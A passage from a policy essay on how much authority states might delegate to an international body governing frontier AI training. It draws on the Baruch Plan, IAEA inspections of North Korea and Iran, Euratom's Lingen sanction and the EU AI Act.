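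A formula cannot account for unexpected developments. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, is generally sceptical of central regulators, but his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good example of why someone needs the power to revise a threshold quickly. When companies began to improve existing models by training them to reason at length, many thresholds drafted earlier would have missed the resulting systems, even though those systems were plainly at the frontier. A treaty that had fixed such a threshold in 2023 would have needed an amendment, and on the Kigali timetable the correction would have arrived more than two years late.

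Pooling can save time too. Hooghe and Marks explain that the International Maritime Organization began to treat silence as ratification because its growing membership made the two-thirds threshold harder to reach. *Decision-making in international organizations*, a comparative study, finds that pooling improves an organisation's decision-making performance by itself, whereas delegation improves it when non-state groups have more access to the organisation. So the speed argument favours delegation mainly where a decision cannot wait for a council to meet, which is plausible for an emergency pause or a sudden change in training methods. A majority vote would be quick enough for the annual revision of a testing standard.

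### What host states can refuse

Only the host state's police and courts can force entry to a data centre. Other states can use chip supplies and market access to press the host government to act, but they still depend on that government to do so.

Even a host state that is willing to stop a training run may lack the legal power to do so. Chesterman argues that companies make many of the most consequential decisions themselves, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to keeping their own digital laws in line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Before delegating the power to stop a run, a charter should therefore require each host to pass a law that gives someone that power. Such a law would be useful whether the international body is intergovernmental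 or supranational.

Security is the harder objection to delegating powers. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal introduced the idea of sovereignty costs in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). These costs are lowest when a state must accept an unwelcome outcome on one issue, higher when it loses authority over a whole class of decisions, and highest in matters close to the core of statehood, such as national security. Abbott and Snidal also warn that delegation produces the largest unexpected sovereignty costs, because nobody can foresee everything an independent official or court will decide.

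Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on delegation and pooling. The European Union delegates the most, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pool the most. NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe both score zero on pooling but 0.28 on delegation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Governments that refuse to be outvoted on security have still been willing to give officials some authority. This suggests asking host states to accept independent inspectors before asking them to accept majority votes.

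Hooghe and Marks also argue that governments are reluctant to pool authority because they fear a majority vote could set off a political fight at home or alienate a group they depend on, and they can rarely predict which decisions will do so. A narrow remit should reduce this fear, but frontier AI affects jobs, armies and stock markets, which should increase it. The data don't show which effect is larger. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) extended the scores to 76 organisations and every year from 1950 to 2010, with separate figures for each decision area. This helps trace how an organisation's powers grew, but the scores measure what treaties permit, which may be more than officials dare to use.

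Another problem, which arises before anyone votes, is that the transparency needed to show that each side complies with an agreement can also expose a state to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though both would save money. If the inspections needed to detect cheating would also reveal too much, there is no agreement that both sides can accept. States have reason to worry about this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government.

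An inspector at an AI data centre might likewise learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. The best reply is to build technical checks that reveal little more than, for example, how much computation a training run used. To the extent that such checks work, host states lose one of their better reasons for refusing inspectors.

### Drift and the abuse of power

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail the principal that delegated authority to it. It can shirk, by making too little effort, or it can cause slippage, by shifting policy towards its own preferences. An AI inspectorate would be shirking if it accepted company reports without checking them. Slippage would occur if member states had asked a licensing office to prevent catastrophes and it began refusing to license models because they might put translators out of work.

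States can choose the officials carefully, monitor them and punish misconduct. Hawkins and colleagues think this is in principle no harder internationally than within a single state, a more optimistic view than most critics of international bureaucracies hold. But they count the burden of supervision among the drawbacks of delegating, and supervision can go too far. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. A charter should give AI inspectors similar discretion and protect them from such pressure, for instance with fixed terms and a ban on instructions from national governments.

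The voting rule for correcting officials matters as much as their mandate. If a simple majority can overturn a decision, the official has to stay within what most members will tolerate. If overturning it takes consensus, as with the Director-General in the MIRI draft, a single member who is satisfied with the decision can keep it in place. A government that insists on a veto to protect itself may therefore protect an official whom nearly everyone wants to overrule.

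Companies would try to influence the officials as well. They would hold most of the relevant data and could offer officials their next jobs. Limits on moving between the agency and the industry would help, as would a second team that repeats a sample of the agency's tests. Neither would be a complete defence, because the field has so few experts.

Abuse of power is more worrying than drift. An agency that can stop any training run could refuse three of the four leading developers and approve the fourth, creating a monopoly in the name of safety. Whoever controlled the agency, whether its own officials or a few states, could choose the winner. Ball remarks that one can argue against letting any group have absolute control over the development of something as powerful as AI. That argument is reasonable whether the group is a company, a government or an international agency.

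Defenders of delegation can answer that a few people already hold this power. Chesterman points out that a few companies, based in a few countries, hold the most important chokepoints in frontier AI, and that "a handful of men" control them. An agency with a court above it might be easier to hold to account than they are. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it does not excuse a badly designed agency, which could add a new concentration of power to the existing ones.

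Most of the danger in delegating powers comes from combining them. A corrupt director who can investigate a company, refuse it a licence and run a competing laboratory can do enormous damage. An agency that can only block new models, under rules that apply to every developer alike, leaves everyone with the models they already had. It can still do harm by withholding useful technology or favouring one side, but that harm is easier to limit if the agency's orders expire and a court can review the reasons for them.

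### Doubts about any central body

Some sceptics would object even to a well-designed agency. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex, a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Different problems, such as military use and access for poorer countries, need work at the same time. Separate institutions can have different members. They can also make progress through declarations and voluntary norms while treaties on many AI issues remain impossible in the short and medium term.

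The paper concedes that institutions with no central coordinator can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that dissatisfied states can move to another forum or set up a rival one. For much of AI policy that seems acceptable, since two organisations can publish different guidance on AI in schools without serious harm. It would not work for the planned training run, because a developer refused by one body could apply to another, whose approval would undo the refusal. The three reasons make a good case against one organisation for everything to do with AI, but not against one with a single narrow power, provided the states that matter belong to it.

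Ball's doubts are about feasibility. He wrote in 2025 that the rivalry between the United States and China left no path to a global governance system, and he wondered how anyone could police even narrow limits without worldwide surveillance of AI use. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which makes his claim that there was no path look slightly too strong, though the channel falls far short of joint control. His concern about surveillance applies better to a body that regulates AI use than to one that monitors frontier training. Ball himself argues that frontier development is relatively easy for regulators to observe because so few companies do it.

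His alternative is a set of competing private regulators. A government would license them, and developers would choose whether to join one. Developers that met their regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. He says private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can. This could spread good testing methods faster than a treaty would. He also suspects that legislators would underfund a public agency, and points to the American office that enforces export controls on chips, which lacks money despite support from both parties. An international agency could easily be underfunded too. But membership in his scheme is voluntary, so a developer that wants to make a dangerous run can stay outside and accept the legal risk, and the scheme gives foreign governments no way to stop the run.

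Chesterman's doubts concern who would create the body at all. His essay reviews a book by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, which sees room for experiment in today's fragmented arrangements. Chesterman objects that Maas keeps describing what "we" should do without asking which of the actors with power would want to do it. He observes that the major international institutions followed crises: the League of Nations and the United Nations came after world wars, and the nuclear agency after Hiroshima. (He allows for an exception in the Montreal Protocol.)

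If he is right, a drafter should write for two situations. In calm times, states might accept an inspectorate and a panel. After a serious accident, they might quickly accept much more. A text that already contains safeguards would be most valuable then, because panicked governments would probably grant a broad emergency power and leave the appeals court for later.

### Citizens' assemblies as a check on officials

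Governments supervise delegated officials on behalf of their citizens, and the chain is a long one. A voter in Kenya has a say over a government that has one vote among many over an agency that supervises a company in California. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to involve the public more directly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

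1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and should never do, and produce a draft statement within months.
2. People in many countries would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would feed their results into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, which could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

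Parts of this have worked on a smaller scale. In 2022, Meta ran online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A summary of the world's opinions written by such models could be skewed. Her later stages are meant to correct this.

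The assembly's decisions would not be legally binding. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments find awkward to ignore. If the decisions were binding, the host states' objection would return in a stronger form. Of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population, about 170 would be Chinese and 40 American, and the US government is very unlikely to let such a group decide whether an American company may train a model. Members from authoritarian states also might not be able to speak freely.

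An assembly looks more practical as a check on officials. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Members would have time to deliberate on both tasks and would not have to judge a training run overnight. For example, an assembly might conclude that no emergency order should last more than sixty days or remain secret for more than six months. The member states could then write those limits into the charter.

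The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on randomly chosen assemblies and argues for studying the lasting publics whose behaviour shapes democratic life. The objection has some force here because an assembly disbands after it reports, so an agency that ignores the report has little to fear from it. Parties, unions, journalists and campaign groups remain active and can use an assembly's findings, but only if the agency has to publish enough for them to notice a breach.

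### Which powers gain most and least

Verification gains the most from delegation. In the game above, reliable information was enough to make restraint sensible in one case and was needed in the other, and neither rival can produce information that the other will trust. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, whose rational design project explains the features of institutions by the problems states face, call collecting information the least intrusive form of centralisation. Inspectors should be able to choose a site and publish a finding without a vote. The MIRI draft is wrong to require consensus for challenge inspections, where independence matters most. Host states have a fair claim to limits on what inspectors can see, and the charter should make its concessions there.

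Scientific assessment is nearly as good a candidate for delegation, and states would give up very little by delegating it. Independent experts already publish reports, so an international body would improve on them by having a right to obtain the companies' internal test results.

Member states should let the body's officials revise technical thresholds within a fixed range. The treaty could lower the compute limit by a factor of three each year, and officials could lower it by up to another factor of ten when a new training method appears. That would cover an advance as large as the transformer, which the MIRI draft estimates at a factor of 7.2. Member states would decide on any larger reduction and on any increase. Broader safety standards are less urgent and can be left to a majority vote.

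The power to order a temporary pause is also worth delegating, though it is a closer call. Suppose an order idles 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour. Thirty days would cost $144 million in unused chips. If the accident that officials fear would cost $100 billion, the pause would be worth that expense if it lowered the chance of the accident by more than about one in 700. But the company would also lose over half of the seven weeks for which a typical leading model keeps its lead. One mistaken order could therefore ruin a company's position, and a rival's government would have a strong incentive to encourage such a mistake. A pause should require the agreement of several officials and lapse after thirty days unless the member states renew it. Who compensates the host is a matter for separate negotiation.

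One argument for delegating licensing is that a host state has a conflict of interest when it judges its own company's application. But a refusal can last indefinitely, and host states will resist it more than any inspection. Ball notes that companies update their models almost weekly, so an office that had to approve each version would either approve them without proper review or bring the industry to a halt. Licensing the company and its largest training runs would be more manageable. Officials could decide ordinary applications under published criteria and strict deadlines, while member states would vote on refusals of major runs. If the main host states will not accept such a vote, they will not accept an independent licensing office either, and the drafters would do better to focus on inspections.

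Independent judges or inspectors should determine whether a violation took place, because governments tend to excuse their allies. Governments should still decide on the penalties, since trade restrictions and chip embargoes work only if governments carry them out. An official who ordered them without that support would mostly show that the agency is weak.

States should delegate the least power over a joint development project and over the body's own mandate. Scientists can run the project's laboratory from day to day, but states should decide whether to train a system more capable than any that exists and who may use it. Whoever makes those decisions could gain an advantage over every state and company outside the project, so they should require broad agreement among states, even if that slows the project. States should also keep the right to expand the body's powers, because a mandate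 does not limit officials who can expand it themselves.

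## Nuclear energy under three kinds of control

Governments have considered three designs for controlling nuclear energy, so readers can compare the institutions while the technology stays the same. In 1946 the United States proposed a supranational authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, sends independent inspectors, but only to states that have agreed to receive them. Also in 1957, six West European countries signed the treaty establishing Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its inspectors deal directly with companies, and it can place a company under administration.

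### The plan to own the dangerous part

In early 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority and leaving the safe ones to nations. It rejected letting each country run its own plants under inspection. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with it. Under the proposal, any national plant doing dangerous work would be a violation, whatever the government intended.

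Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, took this scheme to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority with these powers:

- It would own or manage all activities that could threaten world security, including every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities.
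- It would license and inspect the remaining activities, such as research reactors.
- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret weapons programme.

Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, so a government that seized the plants on its own territory would get only some of them, and everyone else would have a warning.

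Baruch's main addition was a demand that states agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" because a country that seized a working plant could build a bomb quickly. He estimated that it could do so in twelve months, or less with secret preparation, while a country starting from nothing might need several years.

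By the three-question test for a charter, this design was about as supranational as an institution can be. The authority's staff would decide on dangerous activities, and their decisions would bind dissenting states. The authority would also carry out those activities itself, so it would not need to regulate other operators.

### Soviet objections and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing a much simpler treaty. According to a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith 1946), states would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The important difference was the order of events. Gromyko wanted disarmament first, whereas under Baruch's plan the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

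Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on the majority. The Soviet government also objected to foreigners managing part of its economy. The continuous uranium surveys would have sent outsiders across a country that kept even ordinary maps secret.

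On 30 December, the Commission approved the substance of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan, including its proposal to remove the veto. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the Commission's reports. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes six years of almost fruitless debate over what inspectors could see and measure, after which the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

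### Why it failed

One explanation blames the plan's failure on its veto clause. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech were privately calling the clause "unrealistic". Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen the consultants, thought it added nothing useful and would almost certainly put the Russians off. He had a point about its usefulness, since other countries could punish a great power for breaking the treaty only by risking war, whatever the voting rule. But Gromyko also objected to putting foreign managers in Soviet plants, which the plan would have done even without the clause.

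A second explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any plan that denied him one. He had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, makes a weaker claim, that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This leaves a slight possibility that a better offer would have interested them.

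The third explanation is that the offer was poor. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the American monopoly would end anyway and that international control would probably end it sooner. The United States was therefore offering to give up a temporary advantage in stages, and Baruch made each concession subject to American constitutional procedures. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and open its territory well before the last American bomb was gone. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, in the middle of the negotiations, which is unlikely to have helped.

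The second and third explanations fit together and jointly seem stronger than the first. A government that is behind has little reason to freeze its position in return for a promise from the leader. For AI, this suggests that the leading states should accept the same measure, such as a register of chips in both the United States and China, on the same day, even if they have to start with a weaker one.

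### The IAEA's Board

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 led to a much more modest institution. The IAEA would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not divert the help to weapons, but it would not require any country to give up its bombs or hand over its plants.

All IAEA members belong to the General Conference, which meets annually, but a 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing. Under the statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If those ten leave any of eight world regions unrepresented, it also designates the most advanced member from each missing region. In practice, 13 members are designated this way. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats reserved for regions. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of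 those voting, though the budget requires two thirds.

This arrangement gives the leading nuclear states permanent seats but no veto. It was controversial from the start. Mayhew found that Israel complained in 1956 of "so tortuous a method", while India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce a new colonialism. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, replied that without producers there would be no agency.

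The critics' fears were partly justified. Ten of the first Board's 23 seats were elected, and some governments believed they had an unwritten understanding that two of those would go to Africa and the Middle East. The region got one in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment giving the region three seats, but at the same session it declined to elect the region's candidate. Britain then proposed inviting two African states to take part without a vote. Some governors called this second-class membership, but Ghana and Tunisia accepted.

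Later changes have been even slower. In 1999 the General Conference approved an expansion to 43 seats. The IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains that two thirds of all member states must accept the change before it takes effect, and by 2026 they still had not. A charter for AI should probably leave regions and seat numbers to a schedule that members can revise by vote, rather than fix them in an article this hard to amend.

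### Inspection by consent

Under its statute, the IAEA applies safeguards (accounting and inspection) to projects it assists and, when the states concerned ask, to other activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such duty, although each has offered some civilian plants for inspection.

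A state therefore consents several times. It joins the treaty, concludes a safeguards agreement, and may add a protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but this took more than six years.

Once an agreement is in force, the inspectors have considerable independence, since neither they nor the Director General may take instructions from governments. If they find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass it on to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference can suspend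 a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Stronger measures require the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste.

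On 9 February 1993, Director General Hans Blix asked to visit both sites in a special inspection, which can cover places a state has not declared. North Korea refused, claiming the sites were military. The Board backed Blix on 25 February after seeing the photographs. On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya opposed and 4 members abstaining. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, but it imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later the Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA.

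A bilateral agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in October 1994, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the special inspection never took place.

The inspectors in North Korea acted as delegated officials should, noticing a discrepancy early and reporting it even though the evidence was awkward. But they had no way into the buildings. A supranational order to open them would have changed North Korea's legal position, which was already bad, but it is hard to see what else it would have changed.

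### Iran, 2005 to 2025

Iran's case shows more of the politics inside the Board. By November 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. Under the statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it did not do so while Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. Iran resumed part of its uranium processing in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but postponed the report. On 4 February 2006 it voted to send the matter to the Security Council.

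| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea is in non-compliance | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Iran responded to the 2006 vote by ending its voluntary application of the additional protocol, so the inspectors saw less than before. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December, 15 months after the finding. More followed, until a 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the agreement's limits.

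In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Board noted that this raised questions for the Security Council but put off a formal report. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. In late September UN sanctions returned under a clause in the 2015 arrangements that restored them automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Russia and China did not recognise the restored sanctions.

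Israel had been preparing its attack for a long time, so the vote probably did not cause it, but Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. Even accurate findings from an AI inspectorate may likewise help one state justify force against another, and the accused state may then shut out the inspectors when outsiders most need to know what is happening.

The table's one encouraging result is that the Board has been able to establish violations by majority vote on a matter of national security. Under a consensus rule, China could have blocked the finding on North Korea, and Venezuela, the only opponent in September 2005, could have blocked the one on Iran. Governments that disliked these decisions mostly abstained, and under the statute abstentions do not count against a motion. The Board's majority voting is a better precedent for an AI body than the consensus that the MIRI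 draft requires for inspections, although none of the accused states was among those that dominate the agency.

### Euratom and the uranium from Lingen

Euratom's rules, unlike the IAEA's, apply directly to the companies and laboratories that handle nuclear material. The European Commission, whose members take no instructions from governments, employs the inspectors, who have access to any place, data or person connected with that material. If an operator refuses access, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order. In urgent cases it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

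The Euratom treaty retains a small part of the 1946 plan by giving the Community formal ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium under its safeguards. This ownership is mostly nominal, however, because whoever lawfully holds the material may use it freely.

The treaty lists four sanctions in order of severity: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under administration, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. The best-known case, detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), began with a mistake at a fuel factory in Lingen, in north-west Germany. On 8 May 1990, workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels left a pallet outside, near the store for empty containers. It still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date,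 and replaced them with labels saying the containers were empty. The pallet travelled by lorry to Luxembourg and then by air to Seattle. The company discovered the mistake on 15 May, when its parent firm in Richland, Washington, made a routine radiation check.

Advanced Nuclear Fuels told the Commission about the export the next day. Nobody had stolen anything, and the Commission accepted that the export was unintentional. But it considered a warning too weak, because the company had lost track of material that someone could have enriched further for strategic use, and no second check had caught the error. The Commission placed the company under administration for four months, but only for safeguards matters. The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff.

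The company appealed on 6 October. Under the treaty, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the court orders otherwise, so the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The European Court of Justice granted the request on 7 December, 62 days after the appeal and two weeks before the administration was due to end (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). The delay did little harm, since the company had not objected to the administrators finishing their work. The company pointed out that it had made more than 350 shipments of empty containers since 1979 without such an error, and suggested that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors.

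In its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993*, in case C-308/90, the court considered the arguments that a sanction requires an ongoing infringement and that this sanction was disproportionate, and it dismissed the company's action. By then the Commission had used the same article again, against the British nuclear site at Dounreay, in its *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992*.

At Lingen, an international institution took partial control of a private company, but the case was a very mild test of that power. The company reported itself, cooperated throughout and had no wish to hide anything. The German government supported the system, and the treaty required its agreement on the choice of administrators. Even so, 97 days passed between the company's report and the start of the administration. An AI charter that borrowed this sanction should reverse the rule on appeals, so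 that an order to pause a training run stays in force during an appeal. It should also let the court name an administrator if the host government refuses to agree on one.

### Two inspectorates at one plant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required Euratom's members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but they did not want two separate teams inspecting every plant. Other countries would not have trusted Western Europe to inspect itself.

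A 1973 agreement divided the work between Euratom and the IAEA. Operators send their accounts to Euratom, which checks them and forwards reports to the IAEA. Euratom inspects routinely, and the IAEA verifies its findings by observing or by taking its own measurements. Since 1992 the two have shared more equipment and planned inspections together, but each still reaches its own conclusions. The arrangements for individual sites can be quite detailed. A British minister told Parliament that they were confidential to the operator, the government and the two inspectorates (Hansard, 1993).

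This would suit AI rather well. A national or regional institute could do most of the testing, and an international team could repeat a sample of it. But the international team must be able to choose the sample itself. Otherwise, a friendly institute could show it only the good results.

### What Euratom's success depended on

Euratom's six founding members had already run their coal and steel industries under a common authority and court since 1952. In those five years, their governments had seen European officials give orders to national companies, and their courts had become used to enforcing such orders. NATO provided most of their defence against the Soviet Union, so none of them feared that inspections would leave it vulnerable to another member.

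The exemption for defence was at least as important. Euratom's inspectors may not follow material that a state is processing for military use or has placed in a military establishment. The Commission checks that operators use material as they have declared, and the treaty does not forbid members to build nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty came into force, and its government would hardly have ratified a treaty that banned such weapons.

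Euratom, the only supranational design that governments adopted, left out nuclear weapons, which the 1946 plan was meant to control. Euratom is still useful, since civilian material also needs guarding, but its adoption is not evidence that states will accept supranational control over their most important weapons.

A similar exemption in an AI charter would create a large loophole, because a government could exempt a training run from inspection by calling it military. Uranium in a warhead is at least physically separate from uranium in a power station, but an army and an office worker can use the same general-purpose model. The exemption should therefore cover particular military applications, such as software in a missile, and not the training of the underlying general-purpose model.

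### Chips as the new uranium

The best argument for the nuclear analogy is that both technologies need a scarce physical input. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation. The IAEA's founders similarly planned to make nuclear assistance conditional on safeguards. Such conditions work only while the suppliers cooperate, and a country that makes its own chips has less reason to comply.

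Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while uranium can stick to the inside of pipes. But the tolerances for chips would have to be tighter. At Lingen the accounts differed from the physical stock by about 0.1%, which the Commission considered minimal. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 0.1% of them, the missing 10,000 chips, put together in one place, could reach the MIRI draft's limit in under two and a half days.

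Chips also give off no radiation. A routine check in Richland revealed the missing uranium, but it would not have caught a mislabelled crate of chips. An inspectorate would therefore have to rely on records, electronic signals from the chips and the power consumption of data centres.

One reporting rule from the nuclear protocols would transfer almost directly to chips. Under the protocol printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1999), states must declare every site with more than 10 tonnes of certain unrefined uranium. They must also declare the combined amount at smaller sites with more than 1 tonne each, if it exceeds 10 tonnes across all the Euratom states the protocol covers. A similar rule for chips would make it harder to hide a large cluster by splitting it into small ones, even across borders.

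Belfield acknowledges that the analogy weakens if more computing power stops producing better models, if better methods sharply reduce the computation needed, or if developers can spread a training run across many distant sites. Better methods are already sharply reducing the computation needed, so chip counts must be paired with adjustable thresholds.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The IAEA can ask for the return of nuclear material, and a state that returns it no longer has it. A finished AI model is software, so a state that hands one over may have kept a copy, and if the weights have leaked, nobody can collect them all. Nuclear inspectors can therefore still be useful after a violation, but most control of AI has to come before or during training. After that, inspectors could at best monitor the large data centres where many copies run.

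Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), on the prospects for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, quotes Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, who considers verification practically impossible. He cites the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. The last two, like Ball's worry about surveillance, are stronger objections to policing the use of AI than to monitoring frontier training.

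AI also leaves inspectors much less time. Baruch worried about the twelve months between the seizure of a plant and a bomb. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed would take about 23 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which several governments began to demand extra scrutiny. The Board took 51 days after Blix's request to make a finding against North Korea. A suspicious AI run should stop by default until inspectors have visited, because otherwise it may be over before they arrive.

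In 1946 every serious nuclear programme belonged to a government, so an international authority would have taken over public property. An equivalent authority for AI today would have to buy out or expropriate some of the world's most valuable companies. Euratom's rules, which bind private operators directly, are a more useful model than the international ownership Baruch proposed, because they leave companies in private hands while requiring them to answer to inspectors.

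The greatest difference is in who gets inspected. Accascina is encouraged that nuclear capability in 1953 was also concentrated in two rival powers, and that they had an agency four years later because both had come to prefer mutual visibility. But the IAEA gave Washington and Moscow very little view of each other, since its safeguards did not apply to their weapons programmes. They mostly agreed on how to monitor other countries. An AI body that did the same would inspect countries with hardly any frontier development and leave out the two that have most of it.

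## The European Commission as a regulator of frontier AI

The member states of the European Union have already given a supranational institution direct power over frontier AI developers, including American and Chinese ones. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, restrict their sale in Europe and impose fines. Its decisions bind companies directly, and member states can challenge them in court but cannot veto them.

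The Commission's powers over frontier AI come from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The MIRI draft would ban new training runs at a tenth of that size.

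### What the Commission can do to a developer

Article 88 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so developers cannot seek out a lenient national regulator. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office, which is a Commission department rather than a separate agency. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the main role belongs to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters, which for large American companies is often Ireland.

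The Commission's remaining powers become steadily more intrusive. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

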